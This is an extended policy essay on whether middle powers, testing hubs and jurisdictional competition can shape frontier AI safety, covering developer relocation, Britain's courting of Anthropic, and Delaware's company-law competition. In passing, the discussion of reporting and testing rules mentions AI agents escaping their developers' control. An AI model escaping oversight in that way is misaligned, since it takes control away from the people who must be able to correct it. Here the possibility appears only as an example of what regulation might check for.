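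Counting relocations will miss some of the effect of competition between hubs, because a government may weaken a law after a company threatens to leave, even if no company moves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that the company might pull ChatGPT out of Europe over the draft AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

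## The case that Washington and Beijing decide

Altman could threaten to leave Europe because OpenAI could still have built its models. Most of its engineers and computers were in the United States, as was the only government that could order it to stop. If control over AI development is what counts, it hardly matters whether small states raise standards or undercut one another. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025), Leicht wrote that policy made where companies develop AI has "outsized leverage over the entire world".

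In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for frontier development to slow down. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) sets out the steps this would require. The companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means, perhaps a limit on capabilities or computing power, and then choose who checks compliance. One option was outside auditors with access to each company's internal models, logs and communications, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured. Finally, the American government would have to remove legal obstacles, bind the companies that refused to join and extend the arrangement to other countries. President Trump had indicated that he was not interested, and China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering".

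No middle power has a vote at any of these stages. A small state might supply some of the evaluators, particularly because Singer thinks the science of verification is still young, but it would be checking an agreement that others had made. Singer also thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A foreign test that China trusted could conceivably help them find those signs.

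### Leicht's argument against outside pressure

Leicht made the fullest version of the case in January 2026, in an essay addressed to AI safety advocates. He thinks they have treated middle powers as a way to influence American and Chinese companies. They have promoted safety laws in Brussels and London, lobbied governments to press Washington, and gathered support for "red lines" at the United Nations. He accepts that a market's rules can affect how companies train their models, but he objects to the strategy on political grounds.

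He begins with the conditions under which foreign rules used to work. Mid-level officials negotiated them while politicians and voters were paying little attention. Companies built their procedures around the new rules, and by the time anyone powerful objected, the rules were hard to undo. His example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He thinks the method works best the first time, since opponents learn to object earlier.

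One law is a small sample, and the EU's charger rule, which came after the GDPR, still worked even though Apple publicly opposed it. But the change cost Apple little, and US officials did not regard phone charging ports as a source of national power.

AI gets much more attention. Governments now see it as central to their economies and security, and the Trump administration watches for any foreign authority that gives orders to American technology companies. Leicht doubts that a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI either. Attention can also help safety. Leicht and Singer report that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Such a demand would have been unlikely when few people cared about AI. But the attention mostly puts pressure on Washington, where Leicht thinks the decisions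 are made.

His next premise is that the American government will retaliate, and there is plenty of evidence for this. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that in June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services. In July, members of Congress asked him to investigate the EU's laws on dominant platforms and online content under Section 301, a provision of American trade law that allows tariffs against countries whose practices Washington judges unfair, according to Stanciuc's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026). Days later the EU fined Google $1 billion, and Trump promised new tariffs in return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026). CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports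 that he also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

None of these disputes concerned AI safety, and the EU fined Google despite the June threat. Trump had also just imposed duties of at least 10% on goods from around sixty countries. A government that drops a technology law to avoid tariffs may therefore pay them anyway, which makes the threat less persuasive.

Leicht's argument does not depend on the tariffs being imposed, however. He expects that whenever a European rule becomes too annoying, the developer will ask Washington for help and Brussels will hold back. If he is right, foreign rules last only while they burden developers little. Such rules can still be useful, for example if they make a company report that one of its agents has escaped. Leicht replies that California's law already requires much of this transparency, so the European version adds little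 for the effort it took.

The threat of retaliation constrains Brussels more than Singapore. Singapore's tests are voluntary and carry no fines, so Washington has little reason to punish it for offering them.

Leicht's last premise is that trying to shape AI safety through middle powers does harm. He argues that American safety advocates now have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules, and that their allies abroad have made treaties harder to negotiate by announcing that they meant to constrain the United States from outside. Inside the middle powers, advocates ask governments to use scarce bargaining power for a benefit that goes mostly to the rest of the world, and they risk losing ministers' attention on every other question about AI.

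Much depends on this premise, because if outside pressure were merely unlikely to work, it might still be worth trying, given what could go wrong. Leicht supports the premise mainly with his reading of the political mood, and later events are ambiguous. By September, American executives were asking for a slowdown and for inspectors, so the idea had survived its association with Europe. Trump's lack of interest may have had nothing to do with Europe. Leicht's other reason is that the safety movement has few capable people, and those who draft red lines are not available for other work.

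### Coping with AI instead of steering it

Leicht would rather have these people help middle powers cope with AI they cannot control. He starts with misuse, since criminals using AI may find the citizens of rich, poorly defended countries attractive targets. He argues that governments will pay for defences if they know they cannot regulate the models, but will be tempted to try regulation if they believe they can. Europe could draw some of the money from its rearmament. He also wants advocates to contribute to national strategies on jobs, growth and security, partly because countries that suddenly fall behind may start or provoke wars.

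Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adopting frontier AI in their governments and economies. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht suggests they could get guaranteed access to the models by offering American developers sites, electricity and funding for data centres. He also argues that they should hold on to whatever an AI economy will need, such as Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips, or factories in Germany and Japan that can make what the models design.

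Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this advice is a trap, because tying European industry to American developers would deepen its dependence on them. Chatham House describes a similar bargain, in which a state commits to one superpower's AI in exchange for access, security and lower costs, and may have to adopt that superpower's standards as well. A state that did so would be using another country's tests when it might have written its own.

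Leicht concedes one point to the people he criticises. A middle power that became strong by pursuing its own interests, he writes, might affect AI development again, as a "third center of gravity". His objection is therefore partly that advocates want middle powers to make safety demands before they have the strength to back them. His order may not work either, because a country that became strong on American models and American data-centre contracts might find it hard to use that strength against American wishes.

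### Four futures and the value of a chokepoint

Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, who, like Leicht, work at the Carnegie Endowment, put more weight on how uncertain the future is. In October 2026 they sorted possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and by how far the best models are ahead of open-source and other cheap ones, a gap they call the "frontier premium". They named the four resulting worlds Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

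Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. One or a few companies build systems that rivals cannot copy, because success depends on enormous computing power and the leaders have learned to stop distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China. It then has the means and the motive to ration the best models, and allied government agencies may get access that the public does not. The three think the American restrictions of June 2026 show how such a system could begin.

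Some middle powers, they say, would then do best to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. They recommend looking for chokepoints now because these would be useful in almost every future, especially the dangerous ones. A country that waits for certainty may be too late. Taiwan invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone could know what they would be worth.

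The same two variables affect what a testing hub can achieve. If the premium is large, few buyers will insist on a certified model, and Washington will decide which foreigners may have the best one. If it is small, several developers will sell much the same thing, and a certificate is one way to stand out. American permission also matters less to a buyer who can get something nearly as good elsewhere. But a small premium also means many people will have capable models, including models that anyone can download and alter, so testing the leading developers would cover less of the danger.

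The claim that Washington decides therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much better the leading models will be than the Chinese models behind them. The same lag matters more when progress speeds up, because models improve further in the meantime.

### Cutting off supply to stop superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose that middle powers form a coalition and use chokepoints to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper from the same project, argues that time is short because once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, and countries outside the race will have nothing left to bargain with.

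*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a similar aim but treats the United States and China as essential parties, since together they could bring in or suppress everyone else. Conjecture and ControlAI propose starting without them. Members of their coalition would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to import their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. They would all act at once so that none faced retaliation alone. As more countries joined, the disadvantages of staying out would grow, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

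The agreement would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its people. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce well over a fifth of output but have only about 9% of the population, so the coalition would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. These governments have different relations with Washington and Beijing, and many want more AI sooner.

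Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what he thinks stopping development from outside would take, but those requirements are also his objection. Middle powers would have to threaten the digital infrastructure of a country that has been their ally, with no way to back out partway. The first member to defect could gain large rewards, which Washington could offer to one country at a time. He adds that even a serious public campaign for the plan would offend everyone involved, because overstretched governments would feel they were being asked to sacrifice their own interests and Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate their economy without their votes.

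### Leverage over supply and setting a standard

A country with leverage over supply can back any demand, whether about tariffs, troops or safety, with a threat to stop selling. But it can only use the threat sparingly, because each use gives customers a reason to find another supplier. A standard normally gains authority with use, as more companies learn the test and more buyers recognise the result.

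Threats therefore suit simple demands that are easy to check, such as "keep selling us the model". They work poorly for continuing requirements, such as testing every new agent for its ability to escape, because the threatening country would still need testers inside the company to check compliance. A standard can set out such a requirement, but a developer can ignore it unless something else enforces it.

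Combining them is hard. Suppose the Netherlands allowed ASML to sell lithography machines only if the resulting chips trained models that had passed a safety test. ASML sells to TSMC, TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, and Nvidia sells them to the companies that run data centres for developers. Each of these contracts would have to include the condition, and the machines already in Taiwan would keep working without it. According to Brookings, American export rules cover some chip-making equipment built abroad, so Washington can also interfere with the supply.

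Governments may also prefer to use their leverage for something other than safety. Carnegie advises using it to secure access, which does not by itself make the models safer. Forethought, a research group, comes closest to combining access with safety. It suggests that middle powers first secure access and keep their economic and military weight, then insist that any superintelligence the United States builds will refuse to help crush them. That would be a kind of safety standard, backed by leverage. Somebody would still have to test whether the system would refuse, and the middle powers could hardly leave this to the Americans.

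### Four questions that divide the three views

Schwab and colleagues think nobody can yet answer Leicht from the published record, because most inventories list a country's AI laws but not what duties those laws impose or how binding they are. They agree with him that middle powers acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers, but think these countries can build the machinery such treaties would need. The choice between this modest hope, the fear of undercutting and Leicht's pessimism depends on four questions of fact.

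1. **Can frontier developers choose their regulator?** Hubs can compete only for things that developers are able to move. If a company stays under American law wherever it incorporates, lists or tests, a lax hub has little to sell and a strict one has little to withhold.
2. **Has competition between hubs lowered standards elsewhere?** Company law, shipping and finance have had decades in which to race to the bottom. The fear of undercutting is weaker if strict hubs in those industries kept their clients, and stronger if they kept them by relaxing the rules.
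3. **Do foreign tests and laws change what developers do?** Leicht would expect changes only where they are cheap. A delayed release, or retraining that a developer would not otherwise have done, would count against him.
4. **Does the United States leave room for them?** Washington showed in June 2026 that it can cut off a foreign tester's access. A hub could plan around rare interruptions. It would be in a much worse position if Washington made access a routine bargaining chip, because any unwelcome finding might then cost it the next model.

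## Can frontier developers choose their regulator?

In 2026, Anthropic had more reason than most companies to consider moving abroad. The Pentagon had blacklisted it, Britain was trying to attract it, and it was about to go public. By December it had taken a much larger office in London, but it was still headquartered in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware, and its shares traded on Nasdaq.

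A developer need not move all at once, though, and can put its parts in different countries.

### The parts of a developer

A developer's legal entity looks easy to move. Tesla and SpaceX moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas, as Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes. Moving abroad achieves less, because American tax law generally still treats the new foreign company as American if the old shareholders keep at least 80% of it. Anthropic would also have to rebuild its unusual governance under foreign law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of its directors.

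Anthropic (2026) could freely choose its stock exchange until November, when it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion.

Research staff are easier to spread across countries, because a company can hire people where they already live. Anthropic has a research office in Zurich, for example.

The computers that train models are much harder to move. Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing for training and serving customers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists more than $100 billion committed to Amazon's cloud business and a reported $1.25 billion a month to xAI. Both suppliers are American.

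The computers that answer customers' questions can be spread over many smaller sites. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. But the advanced chips used there need American export licences, so OpenAI can build the site only while the US government allows it.

The weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the easiest part to move physically and would fit on a few hard drives. Customers stay where they are, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue from them in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion.

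| Part | Example | Moving it abroad | What a host could influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Anthropic, in Delaware | Possible, but American tax usually follows | Directors' duties |
| Stock listing | Anthropic, on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Easy before the first sale, costly afterwards | What investors are told |
| Research staff | Anthropic, about 60 researchers in Britain in April 2026 | Easy, a few people at a time | Working conditions, and little about the model |
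| Training computers | Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and xAI | Slow, and needs American licences | Whether a training run goes ahead |
| Computers serving customers | OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi | Easier, but needs the same licences | Local service and the records it leaves |
| Model weights | Anthropic's Mythos, which Washington closed to foreigners for a time in June 2026 | Technically trivial, politically hard | Security and testing |
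| Customers | Anthropic's $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue | Impossible | Anything sold to them |

A legal entity, a listing or a research office gives its host little say over how a company trains its models.

### Could a whole company leave?

In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that an American developer probably could not move beyond Washington's reach even if it badly wanted to. Renting computers from Amazon in another country would not be enough, because Washington can give orders to Amazon. The developer would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property with it.

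The president could use the Export Administration Regulations, which control sales of sensitive goods, to stop a company from moving its chips abroad. Shipping its own controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, even if the company sells nothing. The company could hardly do this in secret, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier developer would need to move millions.

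A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers the money. If the president declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block any transaction in which a foreigner has an interest. A company leaving the country would almost certainly need such transactions, at least to rent an office. The government can use either law without a vote in Congress, and people who break either one can go to prison.

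If the company abandoned its American assets and started again elsewhere, it would need new chips and a bank. But Washington could threaten the chipmakers' access to American equipment and software, and nearly every large international bank wants to do business in the United States. Redwood concludes that the company would lose its place at the frontier unless it was already far ahead.

Redwood also argues that a president would want to use these powers, and compares the public reaction to a developer leaving with the reaction if Lockheed Martin announced a move to Canada. Moving to an allied country would not help much, since Washington has pressed its allies before, over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran. Redwood thinks it would be easier to stop a company from leaving than to nationalise it, because a president cannot seize private property without Congress.

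Critics have pointed out that the Trump administration has allowed chip sales to China and supported data centres in the Gulf. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American firms and a later president can stop them, whereas a company that has left takes its profits with it and is hard to bring back. This is a good reply, but it means that the barrier to leaving depends on policy, and a president who expected to gain from a developer's move to a friendly country could allow it.

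Redwood's claim that moving the intellectual property would be illegal is weaker. The Biden administration wrote an export rule covering the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Washington would need a new order, although its June 2026 order to Anthropic suggests that it could write one quickly. Emergency powers also have legal limits. In 2020, federal judges blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because the emergency powers act exempts "informational materials". A developer could argue that model weights are informational materials too, but it might not be able to pay its staff during the case.

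A third objection is that a developer's staff can leave. Mistral's founders came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and the company buys American chips without US government interference. Redwood accepts that its measures would probably not stop individuals from going abroad with their own money. But they would have to start again without the model weights, and Mistral has not caught up with the companies its founders left.

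It is also hard to say where a whole company would go. The host country would have to be rich enough to finance a frontier developer and independent enough to refuse an American request to send it back. Canada and Britain probably could not refuse. The Gulf states have the money, but they need American chips.

Redwood's argument applies least to the moves developers are actually making. Opening a London office or a data centre in Abu Dhabi adds regulators but leaves the developer under American law, so Washington has little reason to object. A lax hub therefore cannot offer an escape from American law, which weakens the fear that hubs will loosen their rules to compete for headquarters. They could still compete by loosening other rules, such as those for data centres.

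Redwood also infers that developers can no longer use the threat of relocation to resist American regulation. But a developer needs no one's permission to stop selling in a foreign country, as Altman threatened to do in 2023 before withdrawing the threat, and it would lose only that country's revenue.

### Britain's approach to Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

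In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a company's products from defence work. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A week later Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Dario Amodei to offer the city as a base for the company.

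By early April, officials at Britain's technology department had drafted proposals for Anthropic with the support of the prime minister's office. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, they ranged from a bigger London office to a dual listing, with Anthropic's shares trading in both London and the United States. Officials planned to present them when Amodei visited in late May. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing "the dream". In PYMNTS's *UK Courts Anthropic Amid Transatlantic Tensions Over AI Policy* (2026), someone familiar with the talks describes it as aspirational and unlikely.

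In the reported proposals, Britain did not ask Anthropic to do anything about safety in return, such as guarantee a right to test its models before release. Khan's letter offered a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment". Britain was arguably also offering a kind of protection, since Anthropic's quarrel with Washington was about limits on dangerous uses.

About a week after the proposals became public, Anthropic announced London office space for up to 800 people, four times its British staff of around 200, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*. The government's efforts may have helped, and Digit.fyi took the announcement as a sign that they were paying off, but companies rarely find and lease a building of that size in a week. OpenAI, which had no such dispute with Washington, announced its first permanent London office, for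 544 people, at about the same time. Both companies probably chose London mainly for the researchers and customers already there.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq rather than in Britain. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after what Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls the largest initial public offering in history. British savers could buy shares through RetailBook, an investment platform, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. Anthropic sold them about $300 million of shares, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic向英国及欧洲散户投资者售股11亿美元*. That is about 0.3% of the offering.

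The British regulator had little say over even this small sale. A system introduced in January 2026 let Anthropic sell to the British public without writing a separate British prospectus (Yang, 2026, *Anthropic向英国个人投资者配售渠道曝光*). SpaceX had used it in June to sell $364 million of shares. The system is good for British savers, but it also gives companies like Anthropic less reason to list in London.

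The dispute with Washington continued throughout. A judge temporarily blocked the blacklisting in the spring, and Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that a Californian court ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation". But the Pentagon had also made a designation under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one.

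Anthropic could afford its dispute with the Pentagon because the whole contract was worth about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The dispute did not scare off investors either. City AM valued the company at $380 billion in April, and its opening share price in November implied a value of about $2 trillion. A company that can defy its own government and still raise record sums at home has little need to seek refuge in another country.

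The September ruling should worry anyone hoping to export safety standards. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the majority accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national security work. If a limit that an American company chose for itself can look like a security risk, so can one that a foreign government required. A British standard requiring models to refuse certain military tasks could force a developer to choose between its British certificate and its American defence contracts.

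### Keeping companies in

California has had more success than Britain in tying a developer to a place, at least on paper. OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation under the charity's control. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, oversees charitable assets and could have gone to court to block the change. The two sides recorded their terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (27 October 2025). OpenAI also pledged to remain in California, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Delaware's attorney general had similar power over the company.

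Bonta could extract a promise because OpenAI needed something that only California and Delaware could give. Britain had nothing like that to withhold from Anthropic. The promise is also limited, because a company can keep its headquarters in San Francisco and put its computers elsewhere. OpenAI's best-known data-centre project is in Abilene, Texas.

China has gone much further. Several companies with Chinese founders have moved to Singapore to reach foreign investors and customers. The best-known, the AI agent maker Manus, moved its headquarters there in 2025 and cut most of its staff in China. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. Within days, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and ordered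 the parties to undo it.

Manus built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, rather than developing frontier models itself. It had no giant data centres to leave behind, so it should have been easy to move. Beijing still treated the company as Chinese enough to block its sale, because its founders and early work had come from China. Singapore, where Manus had its headquarters, had no say in the outcome. China would presumably do at least as much to keep DeepSeek as it did to keep an agent company.

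Being based in Singapore doesn't determine how American companies treat a firm either. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are incorporated. Washington may add its own restrictions. Anthropic warned investors that new rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

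### Data centres under another country's law

Some governments have tried to attract foreign computers by offering to apply less of their own law to them. In an early arrangement of this kind, made in 2017, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a Luxembourg data centre that has protections much like an embassy's. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers store data in Bahrain under their own state's law.

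Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a broader proposal, the draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. Under the draft, a foreign government could run a data centre in the kingdom for its own use, with legal immunities, or let an approved operator run one under that government's law. A commercial provider could also host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help carry out that state's court orders.

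The arrangement appeals to foreign banks and ministries because they get Saudi land and electricity without having to trust Saudi courts with their data. But it weakens the host's ability to set safety standards, because the host attracts the computers by giving up some of its power to regulate them.

A middle power might do better to place computers in another country under its own law than to host other countries' computers. Britain, for example, has safety testers but expensive electricity. It could in principle place computers in Saudi Arabia that operate under British law, and require safety tests of anything run on them. The chips would still need American licences, and Washington could attach conditions to those.

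### Smaller firms and open-weight models

A small company that adapts an existing model has far more choice of regulator. It can rent computers by the hour, it may have few staff to relocate, and its move to Dubai would not lead a president to declare an emergency. Inference Magazine expects AI to make companies more mobile. If AI agents do more of a company's work, more of that work can move between data centres, and the company needs fewer people who would mind moving. The magazine adds that a race to the bottom follows wherever companies have this much choice. That claim is stronger than the research supports, since Carruthers and Lamoreaux found such races rare.

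A small firm that builds on Claude or GPT is bound by the developer's terms even if it moves to another country, and the developer can cut off its access. A firm that wants to escape both its government and its supplier can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, where the developer is based hardly matters. American export rules generally don't cover published technology, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Its home government can set conditions before release, but afterwards other governments can act only against people who use the model on their territory.

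Open weights solve the problem of access for a testing hub. Singapore's testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's consent, and the US government cannot take their copy away by order. But a developer that never asked for the test can ignore the result.

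## Delaware: company law, competition between states and OpenAI

A company can move its legal home within the United States more easily than any other part of its business, and American states have competed to provide that home for more than a century. Delaware, with about a million people, has been the most successful. *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) reports that in 2024 it was the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If competition between hubs lowers standards, we should see the effect in company law.

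### What Delaware sells

Founders incorporate in a state by filing a short certificate with its officials and paying a fee. The company needs only an agent there who can receive legal papers. American courts then apply that state's law to disputes among the company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company does business. Most other questions fall outside that law. For example, a factory's emissions and a product's defects come under the law of the places where the company operates and sells. Delaware's judges can decide whether a board breached its duty to investors by approving a reckless AI model, but company law sets no safety standard for the model.

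When a company changes its state of incorporation, the board usually proposes the move and the shareholders vote on it. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*, which tracks these votes, shows that they can be close. Datadog, a software company, moved to Nevada in April 2026 with 57% in favour. Two months later, Archer Aviation asked its shareholders to approve a move to Texas, but the proposal got 31% support and the company stayed in Delaware.

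Delaware's main attraction for companies is predictability. Its Court of Chancery has judges who specialise in company disputes, hear cases without a jury and publish their reasons, so a lawyer can look up how the court treated a similar merger decades ago. The legislature updates the law often, on the advice of the state's corporate lawyers. Rival states can copy Delaware's statutes much more easily than its court and case law. Texas opened a business court in September 2024, but its judges serve only two-year terms, and in February 2026 Nevada still lacked the constitutional authority to open the one it had proposed.

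In return, Delaware collects various fees and an annual franchise tax, which is capped at $250,000 for the largest listed companies. Together these bring in roughly a quarter to a third of the state's general revenue, depending on which fees one includes. Private companies pay about two-thirds of the money, according to the law professor Andrew Verstein in *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*. The budget therefore depends little on any single company, but a general loss of confidence among companies would badly damage the state's finances. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 1985 that this dependence helps attract companies, because they can trust a state that would suffer badly if they left.

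Delaware became the leading legal home for big companies partly because New Jersey, which held that position around 1900, tightened its laws. In 1913 New Jersey's governor, Woodrow Wilson, signed antitrust laws that restricted mergers and holding companies, and many companies moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's older, looser law. New Jersey repealed most of the new laws within a few years, but the companies did not come back.

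### Cary, Winter and the value of Delaware companies

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, wrote of a "race for the bottom" in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers decide where a company incorporates and that Delaware needs the fees, so its legislators and judges had reason to favour managers over shareholders. He cited the state's court decisions as evidence that they did. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards that no state could undercut.

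Ralph Winter, then a professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked investors. If Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would find it more expensive to raise money, would lose ground to competitors, and might be bought by someone who would sack the managers. Winter therefore expected managers who wanted to keep their jobs to choose a state whose law served shareholders, and states that wanted fees to offer such a law.

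Some economists tested the prediction in Winter's reply with event studies, which compare a company's share price around the announcement of a move with the price one would expect from the rest of the market. Most of these studies found small gains or no clear change. But a company often moves because it is planning something else, such as a series of acquisitions, and its share price reacts to both pieces of news.

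Robert Daines avoided that problem in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) by comparing companies that were already incorporated in different states. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies had a Tobin's Q (market value divided by the cost of replacing a company's assets) around 5% higher than similar companies elsewhere, and were more likely to receive takeover bids. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found the advantage in Q only among small companies, and only until 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002.

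Neither comparison can fully separate the effect of Delaware's law from the kind of company that chooses it. Still, if managers in Delaware were exploiting their shareholders on the scale Cary feared, Delaware companies would probably be worth noticeably less than others, and neither study found that. The case for a race to the top is also weak, since most of the advantage disappeared.

Winter's argument doesn't carry over to safety, however. It works because bad law hurts the investors whose money the company needs. Lax AI rules would mostly hurt people who own no shares, and their losses don't make it harder for the developer to raise money unless courts make the developer pay for them. Lucian Bebchuk, who was otherwise sympathetic to Cary, raised the same problem for company law in 1992.

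For most of this period Delaware also had little competition. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002) that no other state was seriously trying to attract public companies. By 2025 two other states were competing seriously for them.

### After the Tesla ruling

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth up to $56 billion that Tesla had granted to Elon Musk. A shareholder who owned nine shares had brought the case, and the judge found that Musk had controlled the negotiations. Three weeks later another judge of the same court struck down an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many of its board's decisions. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and in June Tesla's shareholders approved a move to Texas with 63% of the votes.

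Delaware's legislature reversed the Moelis decision by statute the same year. In March 2025 it went further with SB 21. Previously, a company that made a deal with its controlling shareholder could be sure of the court's deference only if independent directors and the other shareholders had both approved it. Under SB 21 either approval is enough for most deals. The law also narrowed the definition of a controlling shareholder and limited the internal documents that shareholders can demand before suing. Verstein writes that the legislature intended both laws to restore confidence in Delaware.

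Two months after SB 21, Texas and Nevada loosened their laws. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake before suing on the company's behalf, and Nevada requires little more of a controlling shareholder than not pressuring directors to breach their duties. Delaware's supreme court restored Musk's pay in December 2025.

Analysis Group counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and the start of July 2026, and five that moved there. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, after SB 21 had been in force for most of a year. Companies have left steadily, but they are a small share of the total. The United States had 3,579 listed companies of that size, and if two-thirds of them were Delaware companies, as in the Fortune 500, about 1.4% had left.

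Newly listed companies give a better picture of Delaware's appeal. Its share of large stock-market debuts fell to 77% in 2025 and recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026. Measured by value, its share in those six months was only 7%, because SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed as a Texas company worth $1.77 trillion. But a single company can swing this measure, and adding Anthropic, a Delaware company that listed in November at about $2 trillion, would bring Delaware's share back above half.

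Verstein counted new corporations of every size up to October 2025. Delaware had averaged 1,090 a week from 2020 to 2024, and in 2025 it gained 309 more a week, about 30% above 2024, while the number in the rest of the country stayed flat. The rise began before SB 21 was announced, so the law is unlikely to have started it. Verstein can't say what did, but he suggests that Trump's election may have played a part.

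These events fit Carruthers and Lamoreaux's strict definition of a regulatory race, which few of the AI cases do. Companies moved because the law differed, and legislators changed the law to influence them. All three states weakened shareholders' protection against a controlling owner. Delaware did so before many large companies had left. According to Analysis Group's first count, its net loss to other states was only 11 large companies by the middle of 2025, several months after SB 21 passed. The possibility of an exodus apparently influenced the legislature far more than actual departures.

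The companies that left Delaware were unusual in how much voting power their executives held. Nine of the ten largest reincorporations on Analysis Group's list were departures from Delaware, and in eight of those one or two executives held between 22% and 78% of the votes. Michael Dell had 78% at Dell, for example, and Brian Armstrong 49% at Coinbase. The Tesla ruling threatened executives like these. Chekroun and colleagues expect the market to divide, with widely held companies staying in Delaware for its courts and founders who want more discretion going to Texas or Nevada.

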